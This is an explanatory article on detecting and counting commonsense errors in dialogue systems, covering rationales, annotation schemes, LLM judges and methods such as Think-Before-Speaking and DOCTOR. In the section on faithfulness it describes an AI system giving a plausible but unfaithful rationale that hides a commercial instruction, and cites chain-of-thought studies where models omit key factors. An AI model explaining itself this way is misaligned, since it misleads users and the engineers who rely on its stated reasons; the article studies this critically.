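# Using a dialogue system's stated reasoning to find and disclose commonsense errors

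## What commonsense errors and rationales are

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, such as a chatbot or a voice assistant. Most current ones run on a language model, a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The turns of the conversation so far make up the dialogue history, H, and the system's next turn is the reply, R. Producing a reply is a matter of sampling: for a given history the model assigns a probability to every possible reply, P(R|H), and the system draws one. It draws piece by piece, each piece (a token) being a word or part of a word, so the probability of a whole reply y₁ … yₘ is a product:

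P(R|H) = P(y₁|H) × P(y₂|H, y₁) × … × P(yₘ|H, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A commonsense inference is an unstated conclusion about everyday causes, motives, feelings, objects or consequences that most people would draw from the dialogue history. In an example from *Think Before You Speak* (Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021), one speaker needs to buy some flowers for his wife, and the other suggests red roses. Neither speaker states the two pieces of knowledge that link these turns, that a rose is a type of flower and that it is a symbol of love.

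A commonsense error is a reply that a large majority of people would say conflicts with everyday knowledge or logic. For example, a system might recommend red roses because they will stay fresh in a vase until next summer. The reply is fluent and on topic, but any adult can see that cut roses don't last that long. Giving the wrong closing time for the florist would not be a commonsense error, because common sense alone could not catch it.

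The definition relies on a majority because there is no universally accepted scheme for codifying common sense, as *Commonsense Reasoning for Conversational AI* (Richardson and Heck, 2023) notes. The paper describes common sense as knowledge about the world that we assume every human has, such as that a car cannot be in two places at once. People will disagree about some cases. Many people in France would consider chrysanthemums a blunder as a gift for a wife, because there they belong on graves, but few Americans would see anything wrong with them.

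### Why the knowledge goes unsaid

Speakers leave such knowledge out because they assume the listener already has it. What two people can take for granted together is their common ground, which *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. Knowledge is mutual only if each person also knows that the other has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who will be in town tomorrow. If she emails Fred and Barney separately to tell them, both men know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. Her visit is common ground between them if she writes to them jointly.

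Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, divides common ground by its source. Some of it is personal. If the husband mentioned last week that lilies make his wife sneeze, the florist can skip the lilies without comment. The rest is communal, shared by members of a group, and the widest group is everybody. Clark's examples of what everybody shares are very basic: objects are subject to gravity, living things need food and water and eventually die, and people have names and exchange goods. Getting this kind of knowledge wrong makes a reply look stupid, while forgetting the lilies only makes it look inattentive.

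People can leave it unsaid that roses are flowers because this is common ground. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained why they should leave it unsaid. He treated conversation as a cooperative effort in which people expect each other to follow certain maxims. His two maxims of quantity are to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more informative than that. Someone mending a car who needs four screws, for example, expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice had doubts about the second maxim, since extra information might merely waste time, but he also noted that a listener may look for a point in it. A florist who says "A rose is a type of flower. Perhaps red roses?" sounds as if she thinks the customer is stupid.

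This is a problem for training a system on recorded conversations, which include the mention of flowers and the reply about roses but omit the inference that connects them. *Reflect, Not Reflex* (2022), which introduced a dataset of replies grounded in stated inferences, observes that little dialogue data makes common ground explicit. A model can still learn that mentions of roses tend to follow mentions of flowers, but an evaluator cannot tell from the reply alone whether the model used anything like that inference to produce it.

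### Turning the inference into a variable

In *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation*, Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues (2021) treat common sense as a latent variable, an unobserved factor that affects the reply. They write the probability of a response R, given the dialogue history H and common sense CS, as P(R|H,CS). They note that other hidden factors, such as the conversation's surroundings and the speakers' backgrounds, also shape a reply.

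Think-Before-Speaking, the method of Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, brings the variable into the open by having the model write it down. Call the written inference I. The system first samples I from P(I|H), getting for example "rose is a type of flower". It then samples the reply from P(R|H,I), with that sentence now part of its input. The probability of the pair is

P(I,R|H) = P(I|H) × P(R|H,I)

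and the overall chance of a given reply is the sum of this product over all the inferences the model might have written. In the full method the history also carries the inferences from earlier turns, so the sentence about roses stays available later in the conversation.

The factorisation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any I, even one that has no effect on the response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes "a rose is a symbol of love" 60% of the time and "flowers brighten a kitchen" the other 40%. It suggests red roses with probability 0.5 after the first sentence and 0.1 after the second, so the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. A second model could write the same sentences equally often without using them, and suggest red roses with probability 0.34 after either one. The factorisation describes both models equally well. In a log of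 the second model, red roses would regularly follow the sentence about love, which would look exactly like reasoning. Telling the two models apart takes many exchanges or a deliberate change to the sentence.

### Stores of everyday knowledge

To train a model to write such sentences, Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues took examples from ConceptNet, a graph of words and phrases joined by labelled links. In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) write each link as a triple, such as (dog, HasA, tail). Their release held over 21 million links and a core set of 36 relations. The dialogue paper writes the florist's inference as (rose, TypeOf, flower), though ConceptNet's own label for that relation is IsA. A template then turns the triple into an English sentence. Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues list as one limit of their method that much of the graph concerns what things are and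 how words relate, which narrows the range of inferences their model learns to write.

*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) collects commonsense knowledge about people and events. For some 24,000 everyday events, crowd workers wrote what probably came before, what would follow, and what the people involved intended or felt. The result was 877,000 if-then statements under nine relations. For instance, if X pays Y a compliment, X wanted to be nice, Y will feel flattered, and Y will probably return the compliment. Other workers checked a sample and judged about 86% of the statements valid, so people sometimes reject even commonsense statements that other people wrote.

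ConceptNet and ATOMIC are finite lists, and conversations soon raise situations that no list covers. *COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin et al., 2019) therefore trained a language model on both to complete triples it had never seen. Given "take a nap" and the relation Causes, for example, the model should produce something like "have energy". Human judges accepted 91.7% of its top answers for ConceptNet relations and 77.5% for ATOMIC events. The ATOMIC figure dropped to about 56% when the model had to supply ten candidates per question. Current language models can write statements of this kind when prompted, so a builder no longer has to start with a graph. The older resources matter mainly because early experiments on stated inferences in dialogue used them.

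### When the model writes its rationale

A rationale is text in which a model states the inferences said to support a reply. The sentence about roses is a pre-reply rationale. The model writes it first and then uses it as input for the reply, so it could have influenced the reply. Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues make the stronger claim that such knowledge faithfully explains the intent behind the reply. The order of writing isn't enough to establish that, as the model with the constant 0.34 shows.

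A post-hoc explanation comes once the reply is fixed. Ask the system why it suggested roses and it will produce an answer, but that answer cannot have influenced a reply already on the screen. It may describe correctly what did, or it may be what anybody would say in defence of roses. The dataset of Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues separates explanation from cause unusually cleanly. They took the last turn of an existing dialogue as the reply and had a model trained on explanations of short stories generate possible causes for it. In one dialogue the reply is "I'm so happy", and the explanation is that the speaker has found a buyer for the house. That is perfectly sensible, and it comes from a model that had no part in producing the reply. (Sensible ones were in the minority. All three annotators agreed on plausibility for only 37% of about 6,000 candidates.)

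Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the resulting reasoning trace is a third kind of text. It also comes before the reply, but it can cover any part of the task, not just everyday inferences. A trace about the flowers might contain a guess at the budget, a draft that suggests tulips, and a second look at the instructions, with love mentioned once in passing or not at all. Most of the evidence on traces comes from outside dialogue. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, cites work suggesting that internal traces may be more faithful than visible output, and other work in which models appeared faithful while omitting key factors.

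### Plausible, faithful and complete

A rationale is plausible if people find it sensible and relevant, whether or not the model used it. It is faithful if the inferences it contains influenced the reply in the way it describes. It is complete if it includes every factor that influenced the reply, to a stated level of detail.

The florist's system might also have an instruction from the shop to push red roses this week because there are too many in the cold room. When the husband asks for flowers, the system writes "a rose is a symbol of love" and suggests red roses. Everyone finds the sentence sensible, so the rationale is plausible. But it is unfaithful, because the system still suggests red roses just as often when a tester deletes the sentence, and suggests tulips when the tester deletes the shop's instruction.

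Now suppose both things affect the reply, so that without the sentence about love the system offers yellow roses, and without the instruction it offers tulips. The rationale is then faithful, because what it states affected the reply, but incomplete, because it leaves out the cold room. Or suppose the system writes "a rose is a kind of chocolate" and adds that the wife can eat the bouquet after dinner. That rationale is implausible, but it is still faithful if correcting it makes the advice about eating the bouquet disappear.

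Researchers have often conflated the first two properties. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and proposed judging faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks or kinds of input. Even the degree is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and its results can vary across tasks and models.

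One proxy for faithfulness is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026). In the flower shop, an observer who has read "a rose is a symbol of love" will expect the system to suggest some other flower when the customer is buying for a retiring colleague. If the system suggests red roses anyway, the explanation misled the observer about how the system works.

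Completeness is easiest to define where someone can list everything that might matter. In *Why Not?* (2026), on automated mission planning, the planner works from an explicit set of constraints, and a complete explanation of why a task was impossible cites constraints that together suffice to prove it. A language model has no such list, so the definition above has to name a level of detail. Measurements can still show the difference between unfaithful and incomplete explanations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) planted hints in questions and sampled many chains of thought for each. For one type of hint, the measured rate of faithfulness rose steadily as more samples were counted, which suggests that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was omission. For two other types, extra samples barely raised the rate.

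### Diagnosis and disclosure

Researchers read rationales to find the cause of a bad reply, so the rationales need to be faithful. The chocolate sentence is ugly but useful because it shows which belief to correct. A charming sentence that had no influence on the reply leads the engineer to fix something that wasn't broken. An omission can do the same, because if the problem is in the shop's instruction and the rationale leaves that out, the engineer may work on the symbolism of roses without fixing anything. Diagnosis can still tolerate some error, since a researcher can rerun a conversation hundreds of times with the rationale altered and can accept rationales that are right about most replies of a given kind.

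The husband sees one rationale beside one reply and cannot test it. Disclosure to users therefore needs each individual rationale to be faithful, and a plausible rationale can mislead users as well as help them. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes that explanations serve among people, including assigning blame to a part of the reasoning and persuading a listener, and it calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

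Users also expect a dialogue system to follow Grice's maxims and tell them only what is relevant and informative. An engineer may want a record of every inference, including that a rose is a flower, but a customer who reads that line will wonder why the shop mentioned it and would much rather know about the cold room.

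## Identifying and counting commonsense errors in replies

To find commonsense errors, annotators read conversations reply by reply and mark the bad ones. Their labels need to be clear enough that a second reader would mark roughly the same replies. Several later datasets build on ABC-Eval, a labelling scheme that Finch, Finch and Choi introduced in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022). For every chatbot turn, annotators answer yes or no for each of 16 behaviours, from empathy to repetition. The commonsense label applies when a response "misunderstands or contradicts common knowledge".

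Hard cases need more than a one-line explanation, so the annotators first labelled three practice conversations full of deliberate examples. After each conversation, they saw which mistakes they had made and why. Anyone who mislabelled three or more turns in the last one could not work on the commonsense task. In the first pilot, people had to keep track of up to nine labels at once and found it too much. After the researchers split the labels into smaller tasks, agreement among graduate-level annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

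### What counts and what doesn't

Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, give a fuller wording, written for ChatGPT, which had misread some of the instructions meant for people. Their question is "If this were the next response in the dialogue, would it contradict commonsense". The answer is yes if a vast majority of people would find the response senseless because it goes against common knowledge, rests on unfounded assumptions, is highly illogical or contradicts itself, or asks something whose answer is already obvious. Responses that are off-topic or too vague to mean anything don't count.

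Other labels cover neighbouring mistakes. In the florist's system they might look like this:

| Label | What the reply conflicts with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense contradiction | Everyday knowledge or logic | Cut roses will stay fresh until next summer |
| Factual error | Encyclopedic or expert knowledge | Tulips originally came from Brazil |
| Self-contradiction | Something the system said earlier | Offers tulips after saying the shop has none |
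| Partner contradiction | Something the user said earlier | Suggests lilies after hearing that they make his wife sneeze |
| Unsupported assumption | Nothing, but the dialogue gives no grounds for it | Hopes that she will forgive him |

These rows overlap. Under the wording for ChatGPT, hoping that the wife will forgive her husband is a commonsense error, because nobody has mentioned a quarrel. The Soda-Eval dataset, introduced in *SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024), puts such assumptions in a separate category. Either choice can work, but anyone comparing error counts from two schemes should check how each classifies assumptions.

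Mendonça and colleagues also mention a useful test case from dialogues written by the language model GPT-3.5, in which the model spoils a surprise party. This is a commonsense error because the reply conflicts with what everybody knows about surprise parties, and no earlier turn needs to contain a rule against telling the guest of honour. Telling a friend about a party is normally fine, so an annotator has to read the earlier turns to notice the mistake, which makes it look like a self-contradiction. If it were one, the annotator could point to the earlier sentence that the reply contradicts.

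Labels like these describe only replies, so errors in a rationale need separate labels. It also helps to have annotators write down the knowledge that a reply contradicts, such as "Cut flowers die within weeks", because a "yes" label alone doesn't tell an engineer what to search for in the system's stated inferences.

### Error rates

For ABC-Eval, 46 undergraduates chatted with four systems selected in late 2021. Annotators marked commonsense contradictions in about 15 to 20% of the systems' replies. These errors seem to have bothered the students, since how often they occurred was among the best predictors of how the students rated a conversation. The systems' displays of factual knowledge predicted the ratings poorly.

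A conversation averaged about 30 turns, half of them the chatbot's. If each of 15 replies has a 15% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, then

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − 0.15)¹⁵ = 1 − 0.85¹⁵ ≈ 0.91

If 20% of replies contain an error, about 96% of conversations contain at least one. This assumes errors are independent, but they probably cluster, because some topics are harder than others and a system that has just said something absurd may build on it. If half of all conversations contained no errors and the other half had them in 30% of replies, the average per reply would still be 15%, but only about 50% of conversations would contain an error.

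The rate also depends on who judges the replies. Two annotators independently labelled 1,634 of the replies. Finch and colleagues report that they marked an average of 333 replies each, or 20%, and agreed on 81.9% of all replies. Both therefore marked about 185 replies, and only one marked another 296 or so. A commonsense error is supposed to be something that a large majority of people would recognise, and counting only the replies that both annotators marked lowers the rate to 11%. A team that wants to apply the definition properly needs at least three people to judge each doubtful reply.

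For Soda-Eval, Mendonça and colleagues checked 100 of the GPT-3.5 dialogues by hand and reported commonsense problems in 12% of responses. They compared this with a rate of 28% for the ABC-Eval chatbots, well above the 15 to 20% in the original ABC-Eval paper. Their rate is higher because they counted ABC-Eval's factual errors as commonsense errors too, to make the two sets of categories match. The published counts fit this explanation. In the replies with two sets of labels, an annotator marked on average 333 replies for common sense and 122 for incorrect facts. If no reply had both problems, the total is 455 out of 1,634, or 27.8%.

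So the 12% should be compared with the 28%, assuming that the hand check used the same broad category. Even then, better models are only one possible reason for the drop. Another is that a student can say anything to a chatbot, while GPT-3.5 never had to handle a remark it hadn't written itself. It wrote both sides of each Soda dialogue in a single pass, starting from a short narrative based on a commonsense statement.

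*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) tested newer systems in six languages. Language models played the users and talked to eight open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 then labeled about 36,000 of the resulting dialogues. It marked commonsense problems in fewer than 5% of dialogues in every language except German, where some of the models kept switching to Chinese or English.

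This rate is per dialogue, and each dialogue had only four or five chatbot replies. If errors are independent, 5% of dialogues corresponds to about 1% of replies. Some of the drop from the earlier 15–20% is probably real, but a language model did the counting this time, and simulated users are cooperative and seldom object to a silly answer. The eight chatbots also date from 2024 and were not the strongest models even then, so the figure is a poor guide to the best systems of 2026.

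Rare errors are harder to collect. At a rate of 1%, someone who labels 500 replies will find about five. ABC-Eval paid annotators $0.92 to check one conversation for commonsense errors, or about $0.06 per reply. At that price, each error found costs about $0.30 when the error rate is 20% and about $6 when it is 1%, or about $18 with three annotators per reply. A company can afford that once, but perhaps not for every new version of its system, and this is the main attraction of automatic labelling.

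### Comparing replies with a knowledge base

One approach checks a reply against a store of everyday knowledge. *ACCENT* (Ghazarian, Shao and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that does this for knowledge about events. The program first turns the reply, together with the turn before it, into triples of a head event, a relation and a tail event. For instance, if a reply implies that someone who likes to paint needs an oxygen mask, the head is "likes to paint", the relation is what the person needs, and the tail is the oxygen mask.

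ACCENT then gives the head and the relation to COMET, the model that completes commonsense triples, and gets back ten candidate tails, such as getting a paintbrush. It converts each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close the original tail comes to the nearest candidate:

score(h, r, t) = max over i of cos(e(t), e(tᵢ))

Here h, r and t are the head, relation and tail, t₁ to t₁₀ are COMET's candidates, and e converts a phrase into its vector. The function cos gives the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is near 1 for phrases with similar meanings. The oxygen mask scores low because its meaning is very different from that of a paintbrush. The reply's final score is the average score of its triples, or 0.5 if the program finds none.

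The researchers compared these scores with crowd workers' 1-to-5 ratings of 100 replies. The correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.17 for the best alternative they tried. It fell to about 0.21 on 100 replies from conversations between people and chatbots. For comparison, one annotator's ratings correlated at 0.58 with the average of the others'. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the ratings, which is too little to decide whether a particular reply is an error.

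A low score can mean that the reply is absurd or that COMET's ten candidates left out a sensible connection, such as a person who likes to paint needing a babysitter. The program also uses only knowledge about events, so it has no relation for checking whether a rose is a kind of chocolate. Its advantage is that each low score comes with a triple, which lets an engineer see at once which connection looked odd.

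### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that labels or scores another system's replies. It works without triples and can, in principle, apply any definition that a person could. Finch and colleagues gave ChatGPT the dialogue history, the next reply and the commonsense definition, and told it to write out its reasoning before answering yes or no.

On average, the human annotators agreed with 43.8% of the replies that ChatGPT flagged (its precision). It caught only 29.1% of those that they had marked (its recall). A common way to combine the two numbers is the F1 score:

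F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ChatGPT's F1 was 34.9 out of 100, compared with 55.6 for the two human annotators scored against each other. Its accuracy was 78.0%, but a judge that never flagged an error would have scored about 79.6%, since most replies contain none. Accuracy is therefore a bad measure for rare errors, and a team that sees it quoted alone should ask for the recall.

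ChatGPT's mistakes in judging replies were often commonsense errors themselves. In one conversation, a person had no trip planned, and the chatbot told them to have a wonderful trip. ChatGPT did not mark this as an error, explaining that people commonly wish each other a good trip even before planning one. In another, a student had just named a dormitory, and the chatbot called it the largest in Chicago. ChatGPT marked this as a commonsense error, explaining that no such dormitory existed in Chicago. The reply may well have contained a factual error, but recognizing it would take specific knowledge of Chicago's dormitories rather than common sense.

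For Soda-Eval, Mendonça and colleagues used the stronger GPT-4 to judge more than 120,000 replies. They prompted it to list each problem with a short comment before giving a rating from 1 to 5, an order that worked better in their early trials. In one dialogue, a hairdresser suggests a shorter cut and adds that they can always go longer if the client has second thoughts. GPT-4 labelled this a commonsense error, explained that haircuts don't work that way, and gave the reply a 2.

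To check the labels, three annotators looked at each of 200 replies. On average they accepted 86% of GPT-4's verdicts, which included verdicts that a reply had no problem. Among themselves, however, their agreement was only 0.359 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. As a rough illustration, two people who each accept 86% of verdicts at random will agree 76% of the time, because both accept so often. A kappa of 0.359 then means that the annotators agreed about 85% of the time. They rejected similar numbers of verdicts, but often not the same ones. When GPT-4 reported a commonsense problem, a majority of annotators upheld it 73% of the time, but the sample had only about 16 such cases.

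People's ratings also move closer to a judge's after they see its findings. In a separate test, five annotators rated 100 replies, then saw GPT-4's list of problems and could revise their ratings. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82. The researchers suggest that annotators had overlooked real problems, which is probably true of some, but a tired annotator can also accept a confident comment about a problem that isn't there. When checking a judge against people, it is therefore better to collect their labels before they see its findings.

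Stronger judges still identify commonsense errors poorly. For MEDAL, Mendonça and colleagues had people label 600 dialogues, including one in which a chatbot advised a user to get spilled coffee off a keyboard with a spatula or a bread knife. They then tested judges including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. On common sense, even the best had F1 scores below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning models mostly did better than models that answer directly, chiefly because they caught more errors, though OpenAI's reasoning models had little advantage over its other models. When GPT-4.1 labeled the same dialogues five times, its labels for common sense varied more than those for any other category except incoherence.

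In MEDAL, Krippendorff's alpha for human agreement on common sense ranged from 0.42 in Portuguese to 0.66 in French, so a perfect score is not a realistic target for a judge. Still, people did significantly better than the best model. The benchmark may overstate how well the judges detect errors, because the researchers picked many of its dialogues from those that GPT-4.1 had flagged, so errors that language models tend to miss were less likely to be included. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and a team with a newer one should test it on replies labelled by its own annotators.

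That test needs a realistic share of good replies. Suppose a judge catches 40% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of sound replies. Among 1,000 replies with an error rate of 20%, it flags 80 real errors and 16 sound replies, so most of its flags are correct. With an error rate of 1%, it flags 4 real errors and about 20 sound replies, so five out of six flags are false alarms. The judge can still save time by cutting 1,000 replies down to 24 for a person to read, but it misses six of the ten errors, which remain among the other 976 replies.

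### Error types that nobody has listed

All of these methods need someone to define the error beforehand, but a system update can introduce errors that nobody expected. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) presents SEEED, a program that tries to find new error types automatically. A small language model first summarises the dialogue, focusing on what may be wrong in the last reply. SEEED then converts the dialogue and summary into a combined vector and groups replies with similar vectors. If a group matches no known error type, a language model writes a definition for it.

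When the researchers hid some error types during training, SEEED recognised them up to 8 percentage points more accurately than the best rival method. In one test on Soda-Eval's data, it scored 39% against 31%. They also tried GPT-4o, which often confused ABC-Eval's commonsense contradictions with uninterpretable replies because the definitions overlapped. This is a problem with the labels as well as the model, since a sufficiently absurd reply is hard to interpret.

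SEEED was tested on the assumption that every dialogue ended in an error, so the tests don't show that it can pick out bad replies from ordinary traffic. It is better suited to sorting errors that people or a judge have already found. In the florist's case, it might group all the replies that treat cut flowers as if they still had roots, which would be much more useful to an engineer than a general "commonsense" category.

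### What a judge's explanation is about

A judge's explanation describes the error but is not evidence of how the system produced it. GPT-4 was right about the haircut, but GPT-3.5 had written the stylist's line, and GPT-4 saw only the transcript. GPT-3.5 may never have inferred that cut hair can't go back on, may have inferred it but not used it, or may have reversed a stock phrase about starting long and taking off more later. All of these would produce the same transcript, and so the same explanation from the judge.

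Even when the same model is both chatbot and judge, it explains an error after the fact, so its explanation doesn't establish the cause. The explanation may not even match the judge's own verdict. When Finch and colleagues examined cases in which ChatGPT disagreed with the annotators, about 2% of the mistakes they identified were explanations that contradicted the decision that followed. An error log should therefore record the judge's comment as a description of what is wrong with the reply, and leave the cause blank until someone has tested the chatbot.

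## Making a dialogue system state its inferences before it replies

Filling in that blank is easier if the chatbot wrote a rationale before it replied. Builders have three established ways to get a short one. They can train one model to write an inference and then a reply, train a small model to imitate a larger one's rationales, or prompt a large model to work in separate steps. More recent work lets a model think at any length and rewards it for the resulting reply.

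All of these methods change the replies as well as the log, and researchers have mostly compared them by asking people which replies they prefer. Those preferences matter because a system that replies badly is unlikely to be deployed, however well it explains itself. But people can prefer a reply because it is warmer or more detailed, even if it makes no more sense than the alternative.

### Training one model to write both

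Recorded conversations don't include the inferences, so Zhou and colleagues made the training examples for Think-Before-Speaking (TBS) automatically, by matching conversations to ConceptNet. Their simpler method, hard matching, reduces each content word to its dictionary form and finds triples that link a concept in one turn to a concept in the next. For example, it matches the customer's "flowers" and the florist's "roses" to (rose, TypeOf, flower).

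Hard matching fails if the florist suggests "a dozen long-stemmed reds". Soft matching requires only one of the triple's concepts to appear in the first turn. It converts the two turns together into a vector, does the same with every candidate triple, and keeps the triples closest in meaning to the turns. From training conversations with about 159,000 utterances, hard matching produced 57,000 training examples with knowledge attached, and soft matching produced 71,000.

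Besides plain statements, the researchers tried writing the triples as questions with answers ("What is a type of flower? Rose is a type of flower."). Each training example now had a history H, some knowledge I and a reply R, and the model learned two tasks from it. Training pushes down a number called a loss, and here there were two:

L(knowledge) = −Σ log P(zᵢ | H, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁)

L(reply) = −Σ log P(yᵢ | H, I, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

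The z's are the successive pieces of the knowledge, and the y's are the tokens of the reply. A term is large when the model gave the correct next piece or token a low probability. One model learns to minimise both losses. In use, it receives only the history and must generate the knowledge itself.

Both kinds of matching use the human reply to choose which knowledge to put before it. With hard matching, the knowledge contains one of the words in the reply. This probably teaches the model to use the knowledge it has written, because copying a word from it is so often correct in training. It also means that the knowledge in the training data is a link that a program found afterwards between two things people had already said, not what the florist was thinking.

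To choose a format, the researchers had crowd workers compare replies to 300 test dialogues. On common sense, workers preferred the question-and-answer version to plain statements by 54% to 42%, with the rest ties. Soft matching beat hard matching by 52% to 41%. Combining soft matching with questions and answers brought no significant further gain, so the final system uses hard matching with questions and answers.

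The main comparison was with the same base model, DialoGPT, trained on all 159,000 utterances without any knowledge. Workers found the TBS replies significantly more informative and specific, and said they made more common sense. The two systems were about equal on grammar, coherence and how engaging they were. When workers scored replies out of 10 instead of comparing pairs, TBS averaged 7.3 and DialoGPT 5.9, though the workers agreed less about these scores. The comparison is directly relevant to commonsense errors because workers judged which reply made more sense, but it doesn't give an error rate, since both replies in a pair could be wrong or both could be fine. DialoGPT is also very weak by current standards, so it had much more room for improvement than a 2026 chatbot.

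Workers judged about 86% of the knowledge TBS generated to be sensible and about 86% to be relevant to the dialogue. For knowledge that COMET generated from the same dialogues, both figures were between 63% and 69%. About 44% of what TBS generated was not in ConceptNet, and workers rated these new statements as highly as the others. Many sensible statements are not very informative, though. For example, "School is related to college" is true, and relevant to someone who is leaving a job to study, but an engineer would not learn much from it.

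Better ratings for the knowledge did not always mean better replies. When Zhou and colleagues trained one model for knowledge and another for replies, the share of relevant knowledge rose to about 90%, but the replies got worse. They also gave a model knowledge matched to the actual human reply, which should have been a large advantage, but workers still thought the TBS replies made more common sense. The researchers suggest this is because TBS made more use of its knowledge. Workers saw the knowledge reflected in the reply 77% of the time for TBS and only about 55% of the time for the other model. But a reader who sees the word "rose" in both the knowledge and the reply will say the knowledge was used, so the 77% measures how well the two texts fit together. Replies got worse when the researchers gave TBS knowledge from an unrelated dialogue, which is better evidence that it was using its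 input.

TBS takes little compute to run and needs no knowledge base after training. Its main practical flaw is that it always generates knowledge, even when the user has only said thank you.

*DemMA* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar design with a much richer rationale. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model to play a person with dementia, so that carers and medical students can practise. For each turn, the model writes a plan covering things like what the patient can remember and how they feel, then writes the patient's words. Clinical experts gave its conversations 3.75 out of 5 for quality, compared with 2.75 for a model trained on the spoken words alone. That model also lacked training on gestures and facial expressions, so the difference can't be attributed to the plan alone. As with TBS, the plans in the training data were written after the replies, in this case by a program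 that had the patient's words in its input.

### Distilling rationales from a larger model

A single triple can link "flowers" to "roses", but many replies depend on several things people said at different points. Chae, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Dialogue Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Commonsense-aware Conversational Agents*, therefore used rationales with several steps. To generate them, they trained DOCTOR, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the output of ChatGPT, a larger model. This method is called distillation.

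The researchers gave ChatGPT the histories of 10,000 dialogues, each with the human reply that followed. They asked for three question-answer pairs that would lead up to this reply, using 11 relation types from ATOMIC. The third pair was supposed to be close to a guess at the reply. In the prompt, they told ChatGPT to "pretend you don't know the target utterance".

ChatGPT had seen the reply it was explaining, and it is hard to write convincingly as if it hadn't. In one dialogue, Yovani has picked up a coffee mug that Viggo left on the counter, and Viggo thanks him. Yovani replies that he knows how much Viggo loves his coffee in the morning. ChatGPT's third answer is that Yovani might want to convey that he understands how important coffee is to Viggo. Nothing in the dialogue history supports this, and if anything, forgetting the mug suggests the opposite. DOCTOR then had to learn to produce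 this answer from the history alone, so it learned to guess and to state its guesses as confidently as if it had seen the reply.

ChatGPT wrote ten candidate rationales for each turn, about 490,000 in all, and the researchers used two filters to remove bad ones. The first filter removes rationales that look as if ChatGPT had ignored most of the conversation. To build it, the researchers had ChatGPT write some rationales from the full history and others from only the last turn, then trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier was right 93% of the time on new examples.

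The second filter checks whether a rationale helps to predict the human reply. It uses a separate 3-billion-parameter dialogue model, Cosmo, and keeps a rationale Z if

P(R|Z,H) ÷ P(R|H) > 0.95

The fraction divides the probability that Cosmo gives the human reply with the rationale in its input by the probability without it. A ratio of 1 means the rationale made no difference. Since the threshold is below 1, a rationale can pass as "helpful" even if it makes the reply slightly less likely.

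A rationale that passes may lower the reply's probability by more than "slightly". Chae and colleagues calculate these probabilities from perplexity, which averages over the tokens of a reply. If the 0.95 threshold applies per token, a rationale could pass even if it cut the probability of a whole 15-token reply by more than half (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). The average ratio among the candidates was only 1.076, so most rationales evidently made little difference to Cosmo, even though ChatGPT had seen the reply when it wrote them.

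Together the filters removed 25% of the candidates. Only 1.9% failed both, so the two caught different faults. In side-by-side comparisons, people found rationales that passed the context filter more consistent than those that failed it (71% to 29%), and rationales that passed the second filter more helpful than those it rejected (74% to 26%). The researchers also trained one model only on rationales that passed the context filter and another only on those that failed, and people found the first model's replies more natural (70% to 30%). Skipping the filter would do less harm than this comparison suggests, because most rationales in an unfiltered set would still pass.

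A builder puts DOCTOR's three questions and answers in front of the dialogue history and passes everything to another model, which writes the reply. In the main human test, ChatGPT wrote replies with and without DOCTOR's help to conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of human-written everyday dialogues. Judges found the replies with DOCTOR more natural (67% to 33%) and more specific (58% to 42%). The two sets of replies did not differ significantly in how consistent or engaging they were.

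DOCTOR's rationales also did better than those ChatGPT wrote for itself at reply time, by the same margins on naturalness and specificity. This is surprising for a student model so much smaller than its teacher, but ChatGPT had access to the human replies when it wrote the training data, and filters then removed some of its worst work. It had neither advantage at reply time. The whole set of training rationales cost only about $1,200.

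None of the questions to the judges were about common sense. For the dataset, people compared rationales on "faithfulness", but this meant only that a rationale should not contradict the dialogue, not that it had to influence the reply.

### Prompting for separate steps

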